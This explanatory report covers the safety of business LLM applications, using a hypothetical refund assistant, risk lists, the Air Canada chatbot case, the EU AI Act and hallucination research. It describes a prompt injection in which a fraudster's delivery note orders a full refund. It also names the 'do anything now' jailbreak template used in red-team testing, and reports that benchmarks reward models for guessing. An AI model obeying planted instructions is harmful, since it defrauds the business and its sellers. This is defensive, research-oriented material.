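# Safety of large language model applications in business: what it means, how it is achieved and where research falls short

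## What an enterprise LLM application is and what "safe" means for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to text. Most companies that use an LLM take one trained by a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and build a product around it, such as a customer-service assistant, a search tool for staff or a program that checks invoices. The LLM application is the whole product, which includes the model and the company's instructions, documents, software tools, filters and human reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts such as user interfaces or content filters.

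The instructions, document search and filters that a company adds to a model all change how safely the finished product behaves, and customers use the finished product. Yet most safety testing covers only the model. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Measuring What Matters*, drawing on their experience of testing chatbots at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

### One request, from message to reply

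A hypothetical retailer has a refund assistant on its website. The assistant uses the retailer's policy documents to answer questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds. It handles 10,000 conversations a month, each ending in a refund decision worth $80 on average, for a total of about $800,000 a month.

A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The application's ordinary code joins this user message to the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions to discuss only orders and refunds, follow the policy and promise no exceptions. The code also searches the policy documents for passages on damaged goods and adds the best matches for the model to answer from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives the message, instructions and passages as one long piece of text.

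Instead of a reply, the model can generate a structured request to use a tool, in this case the order database. The code runs the lookup, adds the result (delivered 12 days ago, $80, paid by card) to the text and calls the model again. This time the model generates a request to refund $80. An application that takes actions through software tools like this, often in several steps, is an agent. The model only generates the text of the request, and the refund happens only if the retailer's code carries it out. The retailer can also add a guardrail, a separate check that blocks or flags an application's inputs, outputs or actions. One guardrail might compare the proposed refund with the price on the order before the code issues it, and another might scan the reply for a different customer's details before the grinder's owner sees it.

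A rule can be enforced more reliably in code than by an instruction in the system prompt. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested this on an investment-briefing assistant that covers 25 listed Korean companies. They kept the model fixed and changed only how they enforced two rules, which were to recommend no investments and to show the reader no internal records. Violations reached the reader when the rules were only in the prompt, but none did when the checks were built into the code. An external guardrail also stopped the violations, but it blocked acceptable answers too, and the assistant was useful in only 88 of 120 cases, compared with all 120 with the built-in checks. Both rules concern wording that a program can recognise, whereas a rule such as "treat the customer fairly" gives a program much less to check.

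### Who controls what

The developer trains the model, chooses its training data, shapes what it refuses by default and decides when to withdraw an old version. The deployer is the organisation that puts an application built on the model into use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts both internal tools for staff and products for customers as deployment. The retailer is a deployer. It picks the model and controls the system prompt, documents, tools and guardrails, but it usually cannot alter or inspect the model's training.

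*Framing Risk* (2023) notes that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. It is a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risk, which is widely used and now under revision.

Users control little beyond what they type. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that most end users have little influence over the design of these systems. Third parties have even less. In one of the paper's examples, a physician uses an LLM to take clinical notes, and the patient, who never uses the system, bears its mistakes. The refund assistant also affects third parties, such as the person whose address appears on a gift order, or the small seller on the retailer's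 marketplace who pays for a refund that the assistant should have declined.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Asking whether the refund assistant is safe may mean asking whether the model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this concern "upstream" because it does not depend on any particular application. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream", meaning that it assesses a system for a particular use, such as a self-driving car for the roads, speeds and weather it will meet. An assistant can do perfectly upstream by refusing every request about bombs, yet do badly downstream by turning away customers with valid claims because the document search keeps finding last year's policy.

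A shop manager who calls the assistant safe is more likely to mean that it does its task dependably, getting refunds right day after day. A dependable assistant can still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose a fraudster writes in an order's delivery notes that the assistant must approve a full refund without checks. When the assistant looks up the order, the model reads the notes and follows them, while honest customers notice nothing wrong. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows instructions planted in the content it reads. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) treats safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing hostile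 surroundings from harming the system.

Lawyers and compliance staff usually call an application safe when it follows the law and company rules. An assistant that no fraudster can fool may still tell customers that they have 14 days to return faulty goods in a country whose law gives them longer. A harmless, kind reply can also break a rule. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose user brings up self-harm. The organisation may want the chatbot to avoid the subject because of liability, but a general-purpose safety filter will allow a sympathetic answer.

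Researchers disagree about how much of an application's safety depends on the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that AI safety is not a model property. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but holds that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting. The reply seems right for the retailer, which benefits from a model trained to refuse to explain how to make bombs and could not do that training itself. But the developer's training cannot reveal that the retailer's policy folder is out of date, and adding document retrieval can weaken the model's refusals.

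### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard safety engineering definitions of harm, hazard and risk are in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write product standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. NIST's account of harm also covers damage to civil liberties, organisations and society. This suits business applications better, because a leaked home address can harm someone without directly injuring them or damaging property.

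For the refund assistant, the link between a fallible model and the payment system is a hazard, even when every decision is correct. The harm occurs when a customer does not get $80 that the retailer owes, or the retailer pays $80 it does not owe. Estimating the risk requires numbers. If the assistant decided one case in a hundred wrongly, it would make 100 wrong decisions a month, involving about $8,000. It would far more rarely tell a violent former partner where a customer now lives, but that would be far worse than any refund total.

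ISO/IEC further divide probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The retailer can work on each part by asking how many conversations depend on the out-of-date clause, how often the assistant then gets the answer wrong, and how many of those customers can reach a person who will correct it. A refusal that a customer can reverse with one phone call carries less risk than the same refusal with no appeal. Removing the refund tool would eliminate the payment hazard, but it would also remove the assistant's main use.

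### A working definition

An LLM application is safe for a stated use when the likelihood and severity of its harms stay within limits that the organisation has set and can show it meets.

The words "for a stated use" matter. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model without a description of the conditions in which it will operate, because it has too many possible applications and risks. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, whose makers use it to specify the conditions under which a car should behave properly. The retailer's domain might be refund questions from its own customers, in English, about orders under $500. ISO/IEC would add reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning what people will predictably do whether or not the supplier intended it. For example, customers will exaggerate damage, and some will type in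 a neighbour's order number.

The definition refers to limits because risk cannot be eliminated. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and call it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards.

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use a document called a safety case to show that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers start it at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. The paper also warns of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. A good test result is only part of such an argument. Goh and colleagues caution that a perfect score on their own safety tests does not imply zero risk, because the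 tests cover a limited range of attacks and the same application can respond differently next time.

### Does the definition let companies off too easily?

If the organisation sets the limits, it can set them to suit itself. The retailer could instruct its assistant to discourage claims, count only overpayments as harm, and meet its target every month while customers go without money they are owed. Khlaaf has made a more general version of this complaint against AI developers, arguing that they have been able to "abdicate safety" by judging it by whether a system meets its maker's intent, when that intent may itself be the source of harm.

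The definition therefore works only if outsiders have some say in the limits. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", and NIST expects organisations to follow existing law and sector guidelines, and to set a reasonable tolerance of their own only where none exist. The definition must also count harms to customers and third parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the system meet the needs of users, developers or society. The retailer's grudging assistant passes verification but fails validation.

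The objection is still partly right, because an organisation can set a limit that serves its own interests. NIST prescribes no level of tolerance, and Goh and colleagues, who found no general standard for "safe enough", leave the threshold to each organisation's appetite for risk. But a written limit such as "we accept wrongly refusing one valid claim in fifty" is far easier for a customer group or a regulator to challenge than the word "safe".

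Under this definition, a wrong answer is a safety problem only if it causes harm. A stilted reply about the coffee grinder is a quality defect, but a wrong refusal is a safety problem because it costs somebody $80. ISO/IEC also distinguish quality from safety, though they add that standards may need quality requirements to ensure that a product consistently meets its safety requirements. The same error can be a quality defect in one use and a safety problem in another. Goh and colleagues give the example of a maker of aerospace parts, which may care little about hateful content and a great deal about an invented technical figure, while the priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot.

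Deployers already treat accuracy as part of safety. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The three risks that interested most deployers were accuracy and robustness, regulation specific to the use, and content safety. When accuracy is on the same list as abuse, a hundred small refund errors can take up all the attention because they are easier to find and count than one disclosed address. The definition includes severity for this reason.

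### Safety as reproducible, auditable output

Some writers on enterprise AI define safety more strictly. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) describes safety in commercial applications as a strict requirement for determinism (the same input always gives the same output) and auditability. By this definition, a chatbot that answers the same question in two ways has failed at compliance. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) argues for this requirement in finance because auditors may need a firm to reproduce an AI-driven decision months or years later.

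Current commercial services do not offer exact repetition, where the same request always gets the same output. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested 14 commercial deployments with 70 requests, each asking whether a device's documents met a stated requirement. Each request was sent word for word five times a day on two days, with the least random settings that each deployment would accept. All 14 deployments varied in their output, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Claude Opus 5.5, reading the same documents about a blood glucose meter, returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Exact repetition is possible on a company's own servers. Once Suzuki had configured the server for it, an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, gave identical output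 whenever a request was repeated, across all 700 runs.

Reproducibility does not make an application safe. An assistant could wrongly refuse every claim for a cracked lid and still be perfectly reproducible. Suzuki, who argues for exact repetition in regulated work, says that it does not make an assessment correct, that medical-device regulators do not require it, and that it is not enough to validate a system. Reproducibility does help a company see the effects of a change to the application. Variation can also be harmful in itself, as when two customers with the same broken grinder get different answers.

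Auditability has the stronger claim, because an organisation without records cannot show that it meets its limits. It also does not require the system to repeat its answers exactly. Ahn and Kim's assistant stores a trace of the sources, claims and checks behind each answer. Suzuki considers stored records the weaker option because they cannot prove that the system would still behave the same way today. But a customer who disputes last month's refusal needs to know which policy passage and order details the assistant used at the time, and a stored trace can show both.

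## Deciding which harms count and how much risk to accept

A retailer that promises to keep the harms of its refund assistant within limits has to say which harms it means. It does this in a written risk list, which defines each category of harm for that one application and gives examples. Researchers usually call this list a taxonomy. Testers write tests and engineers build filters from the list, so a harm that nobody listed will probably go untested until a customer runs into it.

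### From a general framework to a list for one application

A company can start from existing lists of risks. NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, lists 12, including confidently stated falsehoods, data privacy and harmful bias. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a much larger public database compiled from dozens of earlier lists. Goh and colleagues recommend borrowing selectively from sources like these. They distinguish texts that may be legally binding on a company, such as the EU AI Act, from those that only offer guidance, such as NIST's framework.

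General lists of risks are too broad to use unchanged. *GUARD-D-LLM* (Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) compiles 30 risks and 95 sub-risks for products built on LLMs, ranging from hate speech to the carbon footprint of data centres. A team running a refund assistant can do little about most of them. It can drop the risks that could not occur in its application or that it could not affect, and describe how each of the others might occur. For example, "data privacy" becomes "the assistant shows one customer another person's name, address or purchases", which a tester can check.

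Adapting a list also means adding harms specific to the application. No general framework includes a refund paid twice, because few applications pay refunds. The retailer can find such harms by following one conversation from start to finish and asking what could go wrong at each step. The document search might return last year's policy, the order lookup might return another customer's order, and the payment tool might run twice after a network error.

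Goh and colleagues advise splitting a category of harm only when its parts need different remedies, since extra categories make a list harder to maintain. The retailer has good reason to separate refusals caused by an out-of-date policy document from refusals caused by a blurry photo of the damage. It can fix the first by replacing the document, and the second by asking for another photo or passing the case to a person. It doesn't need separate categories for cracked lids and cracked handles, because the remedy is the same for both.

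Goh and colleagues also advise taking definitions from the law where possible. Their definition of hateful content uses the characteristics that Singapore's anti-discrimination law protects, such as age, nationality and marital status. For the retailer, a wrong refusal would mean denying a refund granted by consumer law or the published policy, whatever instructions the system prompt contains.

The last step is to show the draft to legal, product, technical and compliance staff. A lawyer may know that customers' rights over faulty goods last longer than the period given in the policy, and an engineer may know that the order lookup returns the delivery address even when the assistant needs only the price. Goh and colleagues do not include customers in this consultation, although customers bear many of the harms. The retailer could partly make up for this by reading a few months of complaints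 or asking a consumer group to comment.

An LLM can help draft a risk assessment. Narayanan and Vishwakarma built a tool in which 30 LLM agents each rate the severity and likelihood of one risk for a described product. Another agent searches the web for known failures of the product's components. The tool then drops the minor risks, ranks the rest and suggests remedies. The researchers acknowledge serious weaknesses. The tool depends on a complete description of the product, can miss risks that only a specialist would notice, and cannot determine whether a remedy works. They recommend using it alongside experts and warn that people may trust its output too readily. This is a particular danger here because readers can't see from a polished list that a risk is missing.

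A short list for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Category | Definition | Example | Who bears the harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | Denies a refund that the law or the published policy grants | Turns down the cracked coffee grinder under last year's policy | Customer |
| Wrong payment | Pays a refund that neither grants, or pays one twice | Refunds an order that never had a fault | Retailer or marketplace seller |
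| False statement of rights | Misstates a deadline, right or procedure | Gives 14 days to return faulty goods where the law gives longer | Customer |
| Disclosure of personal data | Shows one person's data to another | Reveals the address on a gift order | Customer or third party |
| Unequal treatment | Gives worse outcomes to a group that discrimination law protects | Asks customers with foreign names for more proof | Customer |
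| Hidden AI | Lets a customer believe that a person is replying | Signs its messages "Sam from the refunds team" | Customer |

### A government agency's list and its pilot

Goh and colleagues tried their procedure at GovTech, where the list had to suit government chatbots. They chose three main categories. The first is undesirable content, which can distress users or embarrass the agency. It covers hateful, insulting, sexual and violent text, self-harm, and other misconduct. The second is specialised advice on legal, financial or medical matters. Because a government chatbot seems authoritative, people may act on its advice and be harmed. The third is political content, since a public service that is supposed to be apolitical loses trust if its chatbot appears to take sides.

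Few businesses would put politics among their top three priorities, and the aerospace manufacturer and the companion chatbot would have different priorities too. Even within GovTech, a category can apply only to some applications. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical matters, so the agency would not run the medical-advice tests on it.

Some categories have two levels of severity. Hateful content is divided into discriminatory remarks and calls for violence so that the agency can respond in proportion, for example with a warning for the first and an immediate ban for the second. The retailer could do the same for personal data by separating disclosure of a first name from disclosure of a home address.

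The team then tested two chatbots that were about to open to the public. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts, each aimed at one category, and put them into templates that attackers use to make 33,600 intermediate prompts. In one well-known template, the attacker tells the model to play a character who can "do anything now". The researchers recommend including local language and slang, because models trained mainly on Western text may miss an insult in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English.

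The testers sent prompts to each chatbot and read the replies, as a user would, without examining its internal workings. In many cases they judged a reply's safety by whether the chatbot refused the request. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, detected refusals better than the alternatives they considered, such as searching for phrases like "I cannot". The safety score was the share of prompts that received a safe reply.

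The two chatbots behaved quite differently. The tests exposed weaknesses early enough for the development teams to work on them before release, and the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them. But Goh and colleagues publish no scores from before or after the fixes. The pilot is good evidence that an organisation can carry out the procedure, but weaker evidence of how much safer it makes an application.

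They give three cautions about reading a safety score. A perfect score does not mean zero risk, for the reasons given in the previous section. A poor score does not necessarily make an application unfit for release, because measures outside the chatbot can make attacks less likely. For example, if the refund assistant serves only logged-in customers, an abuser is easier to identify and block. Finally, the score measures only safety, so an assistant that refused every request could score 100% without helping anyone.

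The retailer should not copy GovTech's list. Every category concerns what a chatbot might say or discuss, and most of the tests check whether the chatbot declines. None covers a wrong refund, a leaked address or a payment sent twice. Although the retailer would learn a good deal about insults by running the 35,200 prompts against its assistant, it would learn almost nothing about how the assistant handles refunds.

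### When a chatbot misstates the policy

A company can choose its own limits only as far as its legal duties allow. One of the best-known cases about a chatbot's statements, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a refund and came before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Relying on this, Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, as explained on another page of its website, which the chatbot's reply had linked to. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used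 "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a claimant to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to think one part of the site more trustworthy than another.

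Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. It weakened its defence by relying on contract terms it did not produce and by giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The case does not show how a tribunal would treat a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and kept the results. The legal standard was reasonable care, which does not require perfect accuracy, so a deployer with good records could at least argue that it had met the standard.

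The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis and expected many similar cases to follow. Still, the reasoning does not depend on the technology, and a retailer would be unwise to rely on a court excusing a false statement because a model generated it. If the refund assistant tells customers they have 60 days when the policy gives 30, the retailer should expect to honour the 60 days for those who relied on the answer.

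### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, places detailed duties on "high-risk" uses and requires transparency about others. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July, mainly by postponing the high-risk duties, so many guides to the Act are now out of date. The law firm Cooley explains that the duties were postponed because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

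| Duty or ban | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in milder form since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
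| Ban on AI systems for sexual imagery of real people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The retailer's most immediate duty is to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. The Act places this duty on the "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that a company that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if another firm trained the model. The retailer is therefore both the provider and the deployer of its refund assistant. If it had bought a finished chatbot and used it unchanged, the seller would be the provider.

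The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission reads this exception narrowly and says that helpdesk chatbots, for example, do not qualify, because users may mistake their replies for a human's. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant", so naming a chatbot "refund assistant" would not be sufficient. One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. The Commission counts complaints handling as one of these, and a refund dispute is similar. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they indicate what regulators will probably expect.

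Failing to comply can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the July amendment extended this lower maximum to somewhat larger firms.

Telling customers that they are dealing with a machine does not make false answers lawful. EU consumer law prohibits misleading statements about a product or service, and the Commission stresses that the AI Act leaves this law in place. If a machine misstates the returns deadline, the customer has received a misleading statement, even if they knew it came from a machine.

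The duty to educate staff is lighter. Since the July amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, considering what the staff already know and whom the system affects. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For the retailer, this might mean teaching the people who review disputed refunds what kinds of mistakes the assistant makes.

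The refund assistant is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. If the retailer also used an LLM to sort job applications, that use would be high-risk, and the retailer's duties as its deployer would begin in December 2027. If the system was already in use by then, the duties would apply only after a significant change to its design.

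The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out these deployer duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the system to competent people with the authority to act. It must monitor how the system works, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents immediately. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them.

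The retailer could voluntarily adopt most of these duties as a sensible checklist for its refund assistant. Keeping logs for six months might not be enough, though. The tribunal ruled 15 months after Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot, and a company that had deleted its record by then would have had only the customer's screenshot as evidence of what the chatbot said.

### What a management certificate proves

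Some companies cite a certificate as proof that their AI is safe. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. The "system" is the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, not its software. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has, among other things, criteria for acceptable risk, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, someone responsible for each task, and a routine for finding and correcting problems.

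The standard sets no limit on wrong refund decisions, and the auditor does not test the assistant on thousands of refund requests. Two retailers could both hold certificates even if one accepted errors in 1% of refund decisions and the other in 5%. The certificate also covers only the activities the company chose to include, so a buyer should check that the product is among them.

A certificate is still useful evidence that the company has a risk list and someone responsible for it, which a small supplier may otherwise lack. It cannot replace evidence about the application itself or release the company from its legal duties. NIST's framework is also voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that use it, so any supplier's claim to be "NIST-certified" for AI risk is false.

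### Comparing harms by average loss

With a list in hand and the legal minimum settled, the retailer has to decide which harms to work on first. A common method is to calculate the expected loss from each, which is what it would cost per month on average over a long period:

expected monthly loss = conversations per month × probability of the harm in one conversation × cost of one occurrence

Suppose the assistant makes a wrong refund decision in 2% of its 10,000 monthly conversations. At $80 each, these 200 errors cost $16,000 a month. Suppose it also discloses a customer's personal data in one conversation in 20,000, and each disclosure costs $50,000 in investigation, legal work and compensation. The retailer should then expect one disclosure every two months, at an average cost of $25,000 a month.

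Disclosures are the higher priority by this calculation, although wrong refunds happen 400 times as often. The calculation also helps the retailer decide how much to spend on a remedy. A second check that halved the number of wrong refunds would save $8,000 a month, so it would be worth buying at $5,000 a month but not at $10,000.

Expected loss works best when a harm is frequent, each case is small, one case does not make others more likely, and the company making the decision bears the loss. Wrong refunds nearly meet the first two conditions. If errors occur independently and each costs exactly $80, the monthly cost will fall between about $13,800 and $18,200 in 19 months out of 20, so the retailer can budget $16,000 and rarely be far wrong.

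### When the average misleads

The $25,000 monthly privacy loss is an average, and no single month will match it. If disclosures are independent, about 61% of months will have none, 30% will have one and cost $50,000, and 9% will have two or more and cost at least $100,000. Even if the estimated rate of one in 20,000 is right, there is a 22% chance of no disclosures in the first three months, which could mislead a manager into thinking the risk was exaggerated. The estimate is also hard to check, because confirming such a low rate takes far more test conversations than most companies run.

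Disclosures may not be independent either. Suppose a single software fault could expose 600 customers at once, at the same $50,000 each, and has a one in 1,200 chance of happening in any month. The loss would be $30 million, which again averages $25,000 a month. The formula treats this risk as equal to the earlier one, but the retailer could absorb $50,000 every two months for years, while a $30 million loss might put it out of business. The chance of this happening within five years is about 5%. A company that cannot survive the loss would not be around for the good months that would otherwise balance it in the long run.

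Insurance can replace a rare large loss with a regular premium, if an insurer will cover it. A policy might pay for lawyers and for notifying customers, but it cannot make an address secret again once a violent former partner has read it. The $50,000 in the calculation does not measure the harm to the person living there. The retailer needs a separate limit on the probability of harms like this, however little they add to the average.

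Including fines in the expected loss can also make breaking the law look worthwhile. A one in 1,000 chance each year of a €15 million fine adds only €1,250 a month to the expected loss. The retailer might therefore leave out the AI notice if customers seemed to prefer a human-sounding assistant and the extra sales were worth more than that each month. This would treat a legal duty as something the retailer could pay to ignore, so legal duties belong on the risk list as requirements, outside the calculation.

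The average also combines the retailer's losses with its customers' losses. Suppose that 150 of the 200 wrong decisions are refusals of valid claims and 50 are payments that the retailer did not owe. The retailer loses $4,000 on the wrong payments and keeps $12,000 that it owes customers. The total harm is $16,000, but the retailer's accounts show a gain of $8,000, and making the assistant stricter would increase that gain. Lawsuits will do little to correct this, since Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a larger sum and few customers would do the same for $80. The retailer should therefore count wrong refusals separately from wrong payments and set a limit for each.

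Some customers may also bear much more of the harm than others. An error rate of 2% across 10,000 conversations could mean 1% in 9,000 conversations with customers who write in their first language and 11% in 1,000 conversations with those who do not. The expected loss is $16,000, the same as if the 200 errors were spread evenly, but the retailer may have a discrimination problem that the average does not show.

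Expected loss is still a reasonable way to choose between remedies for wrong payments, where the retailer bears the cost and next month will look much like this one. For the other harms on its list, the retailer could set limits such as "wrongly refuse no more than one valid claim in 50, in any language we serve" and "never give the model an address that it does not need". The second limit is a rule about how to build the assistant, so the retailer can check it by reading the code, even if disclosures are too rare to show up in tests.

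## Reducing wrong and unsupported answers

A limit such as "wrongly refuse no more than one valid claim in 50" helps customers only if the refund assistant can meet it. Many of the assistant's wrong decisions will start with a false statement, such as a misquoted deadline or an exception that is not in the policy. Researchers call a plausible falsehood generated by a language model a hallucination. Several controls reduce hallucinations, but each removes only some kinds of error.

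### Why models state falsehoods fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such errors to both main stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that it can learn, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating statements and sorting them. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers prove that, approximately:

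share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The approximation is close when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and when the model's probabilities fit its training text well. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones. The theory roughly predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because their training text repeats it many times.

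In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful and truthful, which removes many of these errors. But they also compare versions by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests have no penalty for guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often.

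Newer models still invent things when they work from memory. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers install by name. The share of package names in their answers that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. A refund assistant must handle more varied questions, but its subject is narrow and the retailer owns the documents that contain the answers.

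### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero. If the probability of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − 9 × (1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only when p is greater than 0.9, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. At 95% confidence, answering gains half a point on average, and at 80% it loses one point. In general, if a wrong answer loses L times as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is L ÷ (1 + L). It is 50% when the loss and gain are equal and 75% when the loss is three times the gain.

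The retailer can work out its own threshold. If a correct automatic decision saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs somebody $80, the ratio is 16 and the threshold is about 94%.

The same scoring also helps compare versions of the assistant. Suppose version A answers all 100 test questions and gets 92 right, while version B answers 85, gets 83 right and passes the other 15 to staff. Version A answers more of the 100 questions correctly, but with a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores 92 − 72 = 20 and version B scores 83 − 18 = 65.

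The rule works only if the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper by adding the scoring rule to each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the stated penalty for an error rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The questions were difficult and the models answered from memory, so a model given the right policy page should do much better. Even so, the retailer can't rely on an instruction to "answer only if you are 90% sure".

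### Finding the right passage

Retrieval reduces errors of memory by giving the model text it would otherwise have to recall. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving models web search. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another LLM ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. In the first three subjects, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an LLM judge looked up and read the sources. In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions.

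Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2%. It cut the rate for GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode from 53.8% to 38.2%, although that model's rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The researchers chose obscure subjects to make the test hard, and both developers have since released newer models, so a refund assistant is unlikely to get a third of its claims wrong. Still, the results show that retrieval can remove a large share of errors and leave many.

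Some of the remaining errors come from gaps in the documents. If the retailer never wrote down its rule for damaged gifts, the search will still return the closest passages, perhaps the rule for damaged goods in general. The model may then guess, because its training rewarded guessing and retrieval does not change that.

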